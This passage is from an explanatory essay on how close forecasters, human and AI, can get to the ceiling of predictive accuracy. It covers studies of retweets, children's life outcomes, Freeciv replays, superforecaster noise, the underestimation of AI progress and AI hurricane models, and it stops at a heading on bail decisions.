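R² is the share of the variance that a forecaster could explain if she knew the skill exactly. F equals the irreducible squared error divided by the squared error of someone who always predicts the average, so it is 0 if skill decides everything and 1 if luck does.

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They trained their model on the first three weeks and tested it on the last. Facts about the content, such as its topic, explained almost none of the variance. Basic facts about the poster, such as their number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the poster's usual number of retweets raised this to 42%, or 48% for the tweets with the most complete data, and no other information helped much.

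They take this as a sign that most of the remaining variance is luck. But an older study with less data had explained only about 34% of the variance, so better data had already helped once. Their data on content was also crude. It might include a link's topic, such as sports, but not whether a joke was good. More detailed data on content might still improve the predictions, even though this data didn't.

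R² also gives enormous weight to the few tweets that spread widely, because it squares the errors. Predicting 1,000 retweets for a tweet that gets 10,000 lowers R² as much as being off by one retweet on each of 81 million other tweets. Martin and colleagues note that it is much easier to predict whether a tweet will pass some threshold, and most tournament questions are closer to that.

To see how well a perfect forecaster could do, the researchers simulated 8 billion cascades, or chains of retweets, on an artificial network of 7 million users. In the simulation, everyone who shares a link has a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbor in the network. A link's quality is its R₀, the average number of new people each sharer passes it to. They started 1,000 cascades from the same user with the same R₀, so any differences between those cascades were due to luck.

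| What the forecaster knows about quality | How much quality varies | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Not at all | 93% |
| Everything | By 15% | 60% |
| Estimates with a typical error of 20% | Not at all | 80% |
| Estimates with a typical error of 30% | Not at all | under 60% |

In the second row, better links sometimes produce very large cascades, whose size depends more on luck. The last two rows are harder to interpret. If every link is equally good, noisy estimates of link quality wouldn't make a sensible forecaster less accurate, because she would ignore them. The figures in these rows therefore seem to apply to a forecaster who takes bad estimates at face value, and they probably make the limit look stricter than it is.

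Prediction becomes harder still when something spreads more easily. In the simplest kind of cascade, the average final size is

1 + R₀ + R₀² + … = 1/(1 − R₀).

If each person who shares something passes it to an average of R₀ others, it reaches an average of 10 people, including the first, when R₀ is 0.90 and 20 when R₀ is 0.95, so a small error in R₀ can double the forecast. Even if R₀ is exactly 0.90, the standard deviation of the number reached is about 30, three times the average. (This assumes that the number each person passes it to follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.) Protests and bank runs may be similar, since a few people joining or staying at home can decide whether they grow.

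The real model's 48% would be about half of what is possible if the limit were 93%, and four fifths if it were 60%. The simulation doesn't show which limit is right. It also assumes that each decision to share is a matter of chance, but the decision might depend on things a forecaster could find out, such as whether a follower is awake. The simulation does show that a little chance in each decision can add up to a lot in the total.

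### Why predictions of children's grades failed

Children's school grades turned out to be even harder to predict than the spread of a tweet, even though grades don't pass from person to person. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for families that a long-running study had followed since their children were born in large American cities around 2000.

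*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to predict children's grades at age 15. The competing researchers had 12,942 facts about each child from birth to age 9, including family income, test results and teachers' reports. They could see the later grades of 2,121 children and had to predict the grades of others. The best model explained 19% of the variance, so its typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). Predictions of the other five outcomes were also poor.

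Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families and deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

Some of the causes came after the last survey. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died and she later dropped out of high school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his actual average was 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games instead of working. His mother stopped this when she found out, and his grades recovered.

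Other causes already existed at age 9, but the surveys had missed them. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor looked after her in the mornings and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. She had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but their relationship was far worse than that. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

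All four cases count as irreducible error for this contest, because no model could have learned these things from the data. Lundberg and colleagues distinguish irreducible error from *learning error*, which arises when a model fails to make the best use of the facts it has. Even if every fact were a yes or no, there would be 2^12,942 possible kinds of child, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and only 2,121 examples to learn from. A model that used just 1,000 of the facts, singly and in pairs, would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

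More facts can therefore make predictions worse. They lower the irreducible error but raise the learning error unless there are enough new cases to learn from. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have helped much.

The interviews don't show how much of the unexplained 81% came from each source. The children and their parents also knew how things had turned out, and it's easy to find a cause afterward. Many children who lose a parent or play video games in a basement still get good grades.

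The contest is therefore fairly weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Part of the problem was that there were too few examples. An AI that already knew a lot about other people's lives, perhaps from population records like those used to train the Danish model life2vec, would not have to learn everything from 2,121 children. Events like the death of Bella's father are a more lasting obstacle. The contest also required forecasts about individuals six years ahead, while the superforecasters' questions usually stayed open for only a few months.

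### Whether anyone can know where the ceiling is

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They say the outcomes Lundberg and colleagues studied were hard to predict from what researchers can currently measure, but might be easy to predict from other facts. Government records and children's essays about themselves are already improving some predictions. Nobody can list all the data people might one day collect or know how good future algorithms will be.

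They split an outcome into the current prediction, three improvements that are possible in principle, and chance:

outcome = current prediction + X + Y + M + ε.

X is the change in the prediction from having all the right facts about a case and measuring them perfectly. Y is the change from training the model on perfectly measured outcomes, instead of, say, grades that teenagers report themselves. M is the change from replacing the model with the true relationship between the facts and the outcome. Only ε, the part that remains after all this, is chance. (Yan and Rahal call the three improvements "gains", but in a single case any of them can be negative, and a better model can still be further from what happens.)

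Researchers can see only the total gap between the outcome and the current prediction, which is X + Y + M + ε. If a hundred teams fail to close it, ε might be large, or all of them might lack the same crucial fact. So failed attempts cannot establish a minimum for how much is luck, although better methods can lower our estimate of it.

The argument is much less convincing when the forecaster has a particular set of information. Yan and Rahal define chance as what a forecaster still could not predict with a perfect choice of facts from a possibly infinite collection. That forecaster's accuracy would be close to the physical ceiling. An AI that reads the news has far less information, and we may be able to measure its ceiling even if the physical one is unknowable. Theory can also sometimes show that a limit exists, as Heninger's pinball calculation did, without anyone trying every possible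 source of data.

In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review methods for estimating the highest possible accuracy of predictions, and argue that researchers should use them to decide whether a better algorithm is worth the effort. Their advice is compatible with Yan and Rahal's view as long as each estimate applies to a specified set of data, such as a share's past prices.

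### Worlds that a computer can replay

In a computer game, researchers can find the right probability of an event by replaying from the same point many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, did this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. IARPA, which had funded the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, proposed a similar use of Civilization in 2017.

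In each of eight games, five computer-run civilizations founded cities, made discoveries and fought wars. The researchers saved each game at turn 60 and had the computer play it from there to turn 210 a thousand times, with different random numbers each time. If one civilization captured a city from a particular rival in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the probability of that happening, as of turn 60, was about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

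Twenty-four AI models read a report on each game at turn 60 and answered 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Each forecast p could be scored as (p − q)² because the true probability q was known. The table adds the irreducible error, which is about 0.182 because the questions were spread evenly over that range.

| Forecaster | Error relative to q | Irreducible error | Expected Brier score |
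|---|---|---|---|
| Knows q | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Always says 50% | 0.068 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| Uses the average for similar questions in other games | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.256 |
| Best AI model | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.285 |
| Average AI model | 0.141 | 0.182 | 0.323 |

The irreducible error here is a poor measure of how random the game is, because the researchers chose the questions to cover the whole range of probabilities. The AI results are more informative, though they look worse than they are. Models with adjustable reasoning used the lowest setting, and none of the models had results from other games, whereas the method in the third row did. Always forecasting 50% also does unusually well on questions that cover the range so evenly.

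A more serious problem is that q depends on everything in the saved game, while the models saw only a report of about 4,900 tokens (a few thousand words), with no map. Some of their error may therefore come from missing information, which better reasoning could not have made up for. Of the three ceilings, the replays measure something like the obtainable-information ceiling, but the models had only about as much information as a newspaper would give.

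Lee and colleagues have better evidence of avoidable error from another simulation, in which a disease spreads among 5,000 people. The models received a report containing the facts about the disease and the number of infections up to day 20. A standard set of epidemic equations, using only this report, forecast later infections better than 17 of the 24 models, so those 17 could have avoided at least some of their error with the information they had.

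The same method could measure how close superforecasters are to the ceiling, at least in games, but so far there has only been a small human trial. In an earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked ten people 24 questions about two Freeciv games. The participants' average forecasts were about as accurate as treating every range of answers as equally likely, but the trial was meant to test the format and was too small to show much about human ability.

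Replays also show where Yan and Rahal are right. A Freeciv game is completely determined once the computer has the starting number for its random number generator. Someone who knew that number and could run the program would predict every battle, with no irreducible error. The thousand replays therefore accurately measure the ceiling only for a forecaster who knows the saved game but not the number.

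Alexander notes that the real world is harder to forecast than Civilization. The game's computer players follow fixed rules, while real governments can do things nobody has programmed. Freeciv is therefore a good place to test how well a forecaster reasons about chance, but we can't use the amount of luck in it to estimate the amount in politics.

### Measuring how much a theory has missed

When the same situation occurs many times, researchers can estimate a ceiling without replaying anything. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the *completeness* of a theory as the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves:

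completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error).

Researchers can estimate the smallest possible error with a lookup table. For each combination of known facts, the table gives the average outcome of past cases with exactly those facts. With enough cases in every row, no other method using the same facts can do noticeably better.

One of their examples is about money. A group of 179 students looked at 50 lotteries and gave the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of each one. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Prospect theory, a well-known account of how people treat risk, had an error of 67.38, and the lookup table had 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore

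(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%.

Prospect theory removes only 35% of the naive error, but nearly all the remaining error comes from differences between students, which nobody can predict from the lottery alone. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that knowing how each student valued other lotteries might improve the predictions, and this would also lower the smallest possible error.

In another example, people tried to make up strings of eight coin tosses that looked random, and theories were used to predict the last toss from the first seven. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible openings, and the researchers had 21,975 strings, or about 170 for each opening, which was enough to make a table of how often heads came next. The theories were built on the long-known finding that people switch between heads and tails too often. The best one tested was only 24% complete, meaning it captured about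 a quarter of the pattern in the table.

The two results suggest that human understanding can be almost complete for one kind of simple choice and far from complete for another. Both results are for theories with a few adjustable numbers, though, and a person or team free to use any method might have come closer to the table's accuracy. A high completeness score can also be misleading if a theory is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, a 2020 paper, therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how many conceivable patterns a theory rules out.

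Completeness works only if many cases share the same facts. The Fragile Families Challenge had 12,942 facts per child, so almost every child would have had their own row in the table. The question of whether Berlusconi would leave office in 2011 would also have had its own row. Researchers could put more cases in each row by sorting political questions on a few broad facts, such as the type of event and the time left. But the table would then give the ceiling for someone who knew only those facts, and a good forecaster who read the news could score well over 100%.

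## How much error is left in the best human forecasts

Researchers can look for particular mistakes in people's forecasts on one-off political questions, even though they can't build a lookup table for those questions. If superforecasters could have avoided a mistake with the information they had, they were below the accuracy ceiling by at least the amount of accuracy they lost to that mistake.

### Bias, information and noise

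*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the accuracy of forecasts with the three quantities in its title and illustrates them with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the results should say 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19.

*Information* is whatever a forecaster knows that bears on the outcome. If she learns how the first toss landed, she says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and her score improves to 0.125. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% in every round and scores 0.20. *Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, she again says 0% or 50% but scores 0.25, worse than if she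 had heard nothing.

The informed forecaster and the noisy one both say 0% half the time and 50% half the time, so nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which is which. Identifying the informed one requires many rounds with known outcomes, to see whose changes of mind correlate with those outcomes.

For real events, the model adds up all the relevant evidence, including evidence that will only appear later, into a single number, Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster works from her own version, Z, which leaves out some of the evidence and includes things that don't matter. With Z\* scaled to have a variance of 1,

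bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

Information runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means omniscience. The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes she doesn't know about her own bias and noise, since otherwise she would correct for them.

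Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes/no questions from the Good Judgment Project that stayed open for at most 180 days, using the forecasts people held 30 days before each question closed. They arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. Roughly, bias makes forecasts too high or too low on average, information makes them higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, and noise spreads them out more than the information justifies.

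| Forecasters | Bias | Information | Noise | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The effect of changing noise, bias or information depends on the other two, so the researchers averaged over every order in which the three could change. In the model, superforecasters had 33% less error than members of trained teams. Lower noise accounted for 17 of those percentage points, lower bias for 10 and more information for 6. Compared with untrained individuals, the figures were 24, 15 and 8 percentage points. Lower noise therefore accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage in both comparisons.

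This was surprising because earlier accounts had praised superforecasters for spotting clues that others missed. It is still compatible with Mellers and colleagues' finding that much of the superforecasters' accuracy came from greater resolution. A noisy forecaster gives different probabilities to similar cases and similar probabilities to different ones, which lowers resolution.

### The noise and ignorance that remain

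Superforecasters' noise was low but not zero. The paper's formula, applied to the estimates for superforecasters, gives an expected Brier score of 0.130. Setting the noise to zero lowers the score by about a fifth, to 0.102, and also removing the bias lowers it by only another 0.001.

The estimate of one fifth is rough. Superforecasters scored 0.08, which is better than the formula predicts even without noise, so the model fits their absolute score poorly, perhaps because real questions vary more in difficulty than it allows. If the same share applies to their real score, noise accounted for nearly 0.02 of it and typically moved their forecasts by about 13 percentage points.

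An AI that knew only what a typical superforecaster knows, but used it with perfect consistency, would beat her by about that much. It might not beat a team of superforecasters, because averaging their forecasts cancels much of the noise.

Under the formula used by Satopää and colleagues, removing only the noise from trained teams' forecasts cuts their error by 36%. They write that eliminating noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error by roughly half, but this overstates the effect of removing noise alone. They measure noise's share of the improvement from making a forecaster omniscient, which is 56% for trained teams.

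They also suspect superforecasters of a mistake that more ordinary teams did not make. In the last ten days of a question, superforecasters gave change too low a probability on average. Someone who believes that an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will usually score slightly better and occasionally much worse. This worsens their expected score but may improve their chance of finishing first. The evidence is thin, though. Of the events that superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance five days before closing, 1% happened, which in a set of 140 questions is a single event.

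The larger uncertainty is about information. Superforecasters' information level was 0.60 out of a possible 1, but the missing 0.40 includes both evidence they overlooked and evidence that did not exist yet, which the model can't separate. The table shows the formula's results for a forecaster with no bias or noise at different levels of information.

| Information | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
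| 0 (knows only the base rate) | 0.160 |
| 0.60 (superforecasters' level) | 0.101 |
| 0.70 | 0.087 |
| 0.80 | 0.071 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 |
| 1 (omniscient) | 0 |

Going from 0.60 to 0.80 would help about as much as removing all of a superforecaster's noise. A superintelligence that read everything could gain that much or more if most of the missing evidence was in the news somewhere, but reading more would hardly help if that evidence depended on decisions nobody had made yet.

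### Why combining forecasts helps

Forecasters disagree because they make different random mistakes and because they know different things. Averaging their forecasts cancels much of the random error but does a poor job of combining their knowledge.

Suppose two people are forecasting whether a government will fall this year, and about half of similar governments have fallen. Anna learns that the junior coalition partner has been talking to the opposition, and raises her forecast to 70%. Ben doesn't know this, but he learns that the budget is short of votes, and also forecasts 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%.

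Someone who knew both facts should be more confident. Anna's evidence multiplies the odds of a collapse by 7/3, from 1 to 1 up to 7 to 3. Ben's evidence multiplies them by 7/3 as well. If the two facts are independent, in the sense that each would be no more or less likely given the other once we knew whether the government falls, the combined odds are

1 × (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9,

which is a probability of 84%. Anna and Ben can each be perfectly calibrated, and yet governments will fall 84% of the time when both of them say 70%.

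This is why it often helps to *extremize* an average, meaning to push it toward 0 or 1. One common formula replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, extremizing turns 70% into 84%. If Anna and Ben had read the same article about the coalition, the right answer would still be 70%, so extremizing would make the forecast worse. The best value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

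The right adjustment also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 20% of such governments fall, and Anna's and Ben's separate evidence leads each of them to 40%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 8/3, so together they raise the probability to 64%. The formula would instead lower their 40% average to 31%, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. Change was about this rare in the Good Judgment questions, so crude extremizing could easily have moved forecasts there in the wrong direction.

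In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested many ways of combining forecasts from the geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and methods that estimate how information is spread among forecasters also reduced bias and extracted more information. Metaculus takes account of people's past accuracy when it combines their forecasts. It also extremizes the result, though it describes this as compensating for human cognitive biases.

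If a formula can improve on a group's average using only the group's own forecasts, the average left out some of what the group knew. People who discuss a question in a team have presumably pooled some of that knowledge already, so extremizing should help superforecasters less than it helps strangers. It probably still helps them somewhat, because the members of even a good team read different things and mention only some of them. Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters, if its own account is right, also suggests that better teamwork was possible.

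An AI that had read everything Anna and Ben had read could say 84% directly, without the formula. It could also work out how much their sources overlapped instead of guessing a value for a.

### How accuracy falls with distance

The superforecasters' average error was more than three times as high in a question's first week as in its last. In the model of bias, information and noise, superforecasters had less noise and bias than trained teams sixty days before a question closed, but not much more information. Their advantage in information grew as the closing date approached, which may help explain why their error fell.

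One explanation is that there was little useful information to find two months ahead, so diligence didn't help. Another is that early clues are harder to recognize, and both groups missed them. A superintelligence would have a lot of room to improve on long-range human forecasts if the second explanation is right, but little if the first is.

A study of forecasts over much longer periods is more useful for distinguishing chance from ignorance. Old predictions are often too vague to score (Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*), but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected numerical ones in 1988 and 1997. He asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022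 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). The forecasters were specialists and educated generalists, because nobody had identified superforecasters yet.

| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Added error per year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Changes of borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

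Error grew two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons, so there is no single rate at which the future becomes unpredictable. Some of the growth comes from the questions themselves. Hardly any of the borders on the list changed within five years, which made it easy to score well, but 23% of the items had changed by the end of 25 years. Someone who knew only that percentage and assigned it to every item would have had an error of 0.17. The fitted trend puts the generalists' error at 25 years at roughly 0.155, only about a tenth lower.

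For nuclear weapons, the same comparison gives 0.105 for someone who knew only how often countries changed status over 25 years, about 0.08 for generalists and about 0.06 for specialists. These figures are approximate because the published trends are rounded. Specialists seem to have known things in the 1980s and 1990s that were still useful 25 years later.

The specialists' lead also means that about 40% of the generalists' error on nuclear weapons came from ignorance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) also found that the specialists did better at every threshold a decision-maker might set for acting on a warning. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, which might mean that the remaining error was due to chance. It might equally mean that the specialists had not learned what makes borders change, perhaps because borders change too rarely for anyone to learn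 much.

These results rest on very few events and people. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and just 15 of the forecasters were specialists in the subject. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war in that time.

Long-range forecasts also offer a chance to make a purely arithmetical mistake. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

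1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 10% risk every five years therefore becomes a 41% risk over 25 years. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. Someone who said 20% would add 0.044 to her expected Brier score, and the error would not come from a lack of information. The border forecasts show no clear sign of this mistake. They were too low on average, but significantly so only over five years, where accumulation matters least.

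### The failure to foresee AI progress

The clearest known failure of superforecasters concerns AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

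By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
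| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four results were independent, superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models were behind all of them. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Good forecasters who answer enough questions will sometimes see an event that unlikely. The four misses are therefore much weaker evidence of bad judgment than they look, and may amount to little more than one miss.

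The experts did better with much the same public information, but this is weaker evidence than usual that some of the superforecasters' error was avoidable, because anyone who tended to expect fast AI progress would have done well on all four questions. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

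A comparison with two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, gives better evidence of avoidable error. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, although both used information that everyone had. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

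Forecasters have repeatedly been surprised in the same direction, which is less likely to be bad luck than a single surprise would be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected, and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

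Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. Specialists had also expected slower progress than this. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected such a result in about 2054. The AI forecasters made the same mistake as the human ones, even though they rival the best humans on ordinary questions.

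Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He made an avoidable mistake by not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable if both trends were equally likely, but it meant his forecasts would be too low on every such question if the faster trend continued.

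That excuse works better for Todd's middling estimates than for a forecast of 5%. A forecaster torn between two trends, only one of which leads to the event, should give it a probability near the middle. To say 5%, she has to be fairly sure that the slower trend will hold, or that even the faster one would fall short. Todd made the second mistake about mathematics when he gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

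Some people did anticipate the benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. About a year ahead, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, too high on one of programming and too low on two others. The panel that Todd joined expected less than 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but this group had already forecast 40% for a year earlier, so the panel's error is hard to attribute entirely to luck.

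The same 421 people expected the combined revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Even people who expected fast progress did not foresee revenue growing nearly fivefold. They often reasoned from past growth of two or three times a year. This miss looks more like chance than the misses on benchmarks, although a superintelligence that better understood the companies' customers might have done better.

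The best forecasters' predictions about AI were still far too low in the summer of 2026. A forecaster who has been too low for several years can simply raise her next forecast, so at least part of their error was probably avoidable. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI, and the record does include successes, such as the widespread and correct expectation that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

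The correction may not help much outside technology. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well did so by taking steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. The same people did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, where the methods that had worked for technology either did not apply or gave the wrong answer.

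## Where machines have found patterns that people missed

Schwarz expects AI to become a superhuman forecaster partly by finding patterns that people can't see. In several fields with plenty of data, programs already predict better than experts, so we can check how much of the gain came from such patterns. A program may instead do better by using well-known facts more consistently than people do, which can improve accuracy a lot, as the superforecasters' low noise showed.

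### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and strength every six hours and learns within days how wrong it was. Over about two decades, it has cut the error in its Atlantic path forecasts for one to three days ahead by around 75%, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues report in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). If practice and feedback bring people close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, these forecasters should have been close to it.

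In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) compares this gain to a decade of normal progress. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data on the world's atmosphere and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. For storms from 2023 and 2024, it forecast path, strength and the extent of strong winds more than a day further ahead than other leading models could with the same accuracy.

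The improvement in forecasts of storm strength is surprising. Large air currents steer a storm, but its strength depends on what happens in a small area around its core, so meteorologists had thought that forecasting strength well required a very fine grid. But DeepMind's model uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometers, and a smaller version does well at 111 kilometers. Nobody fully understands how, though a coarse map of the atmosphere seems to contain more information about the core than people had realized. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models draw out relationships too subtle for a person to extract.

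In 2025, its first season, the model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly more accurately than the center's official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its path forecasts were more accurate from two to five days ahead. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on the strength of Atlantic storms.

The model's lead grew in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day path errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30% lower than the center's, though its strength forecasts were still only as accurate as the center's (Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). It was still ahead on path in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias had hit Florida. Three days before that landfall, the model predicted its timing to within a few hours, while the main European and American physics-based systems predicted it at least a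 day too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) calls these figures preliminary.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the center, which changes its forecasts gradually because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps jumping. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this. The forecasts from DeepMind's model jumped erratically before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, although they had the lowest errors for that storm. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because one storm produces many forecasts that tend to be right or wrong together. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic that year, and only Isaias became a hurricane, though the Pacific was much busier.

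The comparison favors the humans in one way, though, because they could consult the model's forecasts. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center has used AI models since June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the blended forecasts its staff consult. The staff still predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model alone. This shows that a skilled team with a good model can be less accurate than the model itself, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about geopolitics.

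People outside Google have found both strengths and weaknesses in DeepMind's forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared them with those of Europe's leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. DeepMind gave better probabilities of the storm's position for about 90% of the storms. But its weather maps underestimated the strongest winds, and the spread of its forecasts was not well calibrated. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models generally underestimate storms. DeepMind's cyclone model probably avoids much of this problem because it also learned from records of past storms' actual strength.

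AI still depends on the older science. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models still supply most of the training data and the starting conditions. The programs therefore find their patterns in data that human theory helped to produce.

Chaos seems to limit forecasts to roughly two weeks, so forecasts of three to five days had room to improve. Even with constant feedback, the best experts in the field had evidently left a day's worth of avoidable error in theirs.

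### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one new photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs revealed a patient's sex, so the network had found a pattern people had missed, rather than applying a known one more consistently.

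The same photographs were much less useful for predicting the future. The researchers tried to predict who would have a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event within five years. In pairs of patients where only one had such an event, the network gave that patient the higher risk 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard European risk score. Adding the photograph to facts like age, blood pressure and smoking improved the result by only about one percentage point.

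The network had probably detected much of what a doctor learns by asking the patient's age and measuring their blood pressure. A signal that no expert can see can still add little to a forecast if it duplicates information experts already have.

Later work confirmed that a person's sex can be predicted from a photograph of the retina, though less reliably when the eye is diseased. In a 2021 test on patients from a London eye hospital, a model built by Edward Korot and colleagues was right for about 85% of healthy eyes and 69% of eyes with disease at the center of the retina. Japanese researchers found that a simple formula based on the photograph's colors and the positions of blood vessels also predicts sex fairly well. People can therefore use at least part of the pattern now that they know to look for it.

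### Judges' decisions about bail

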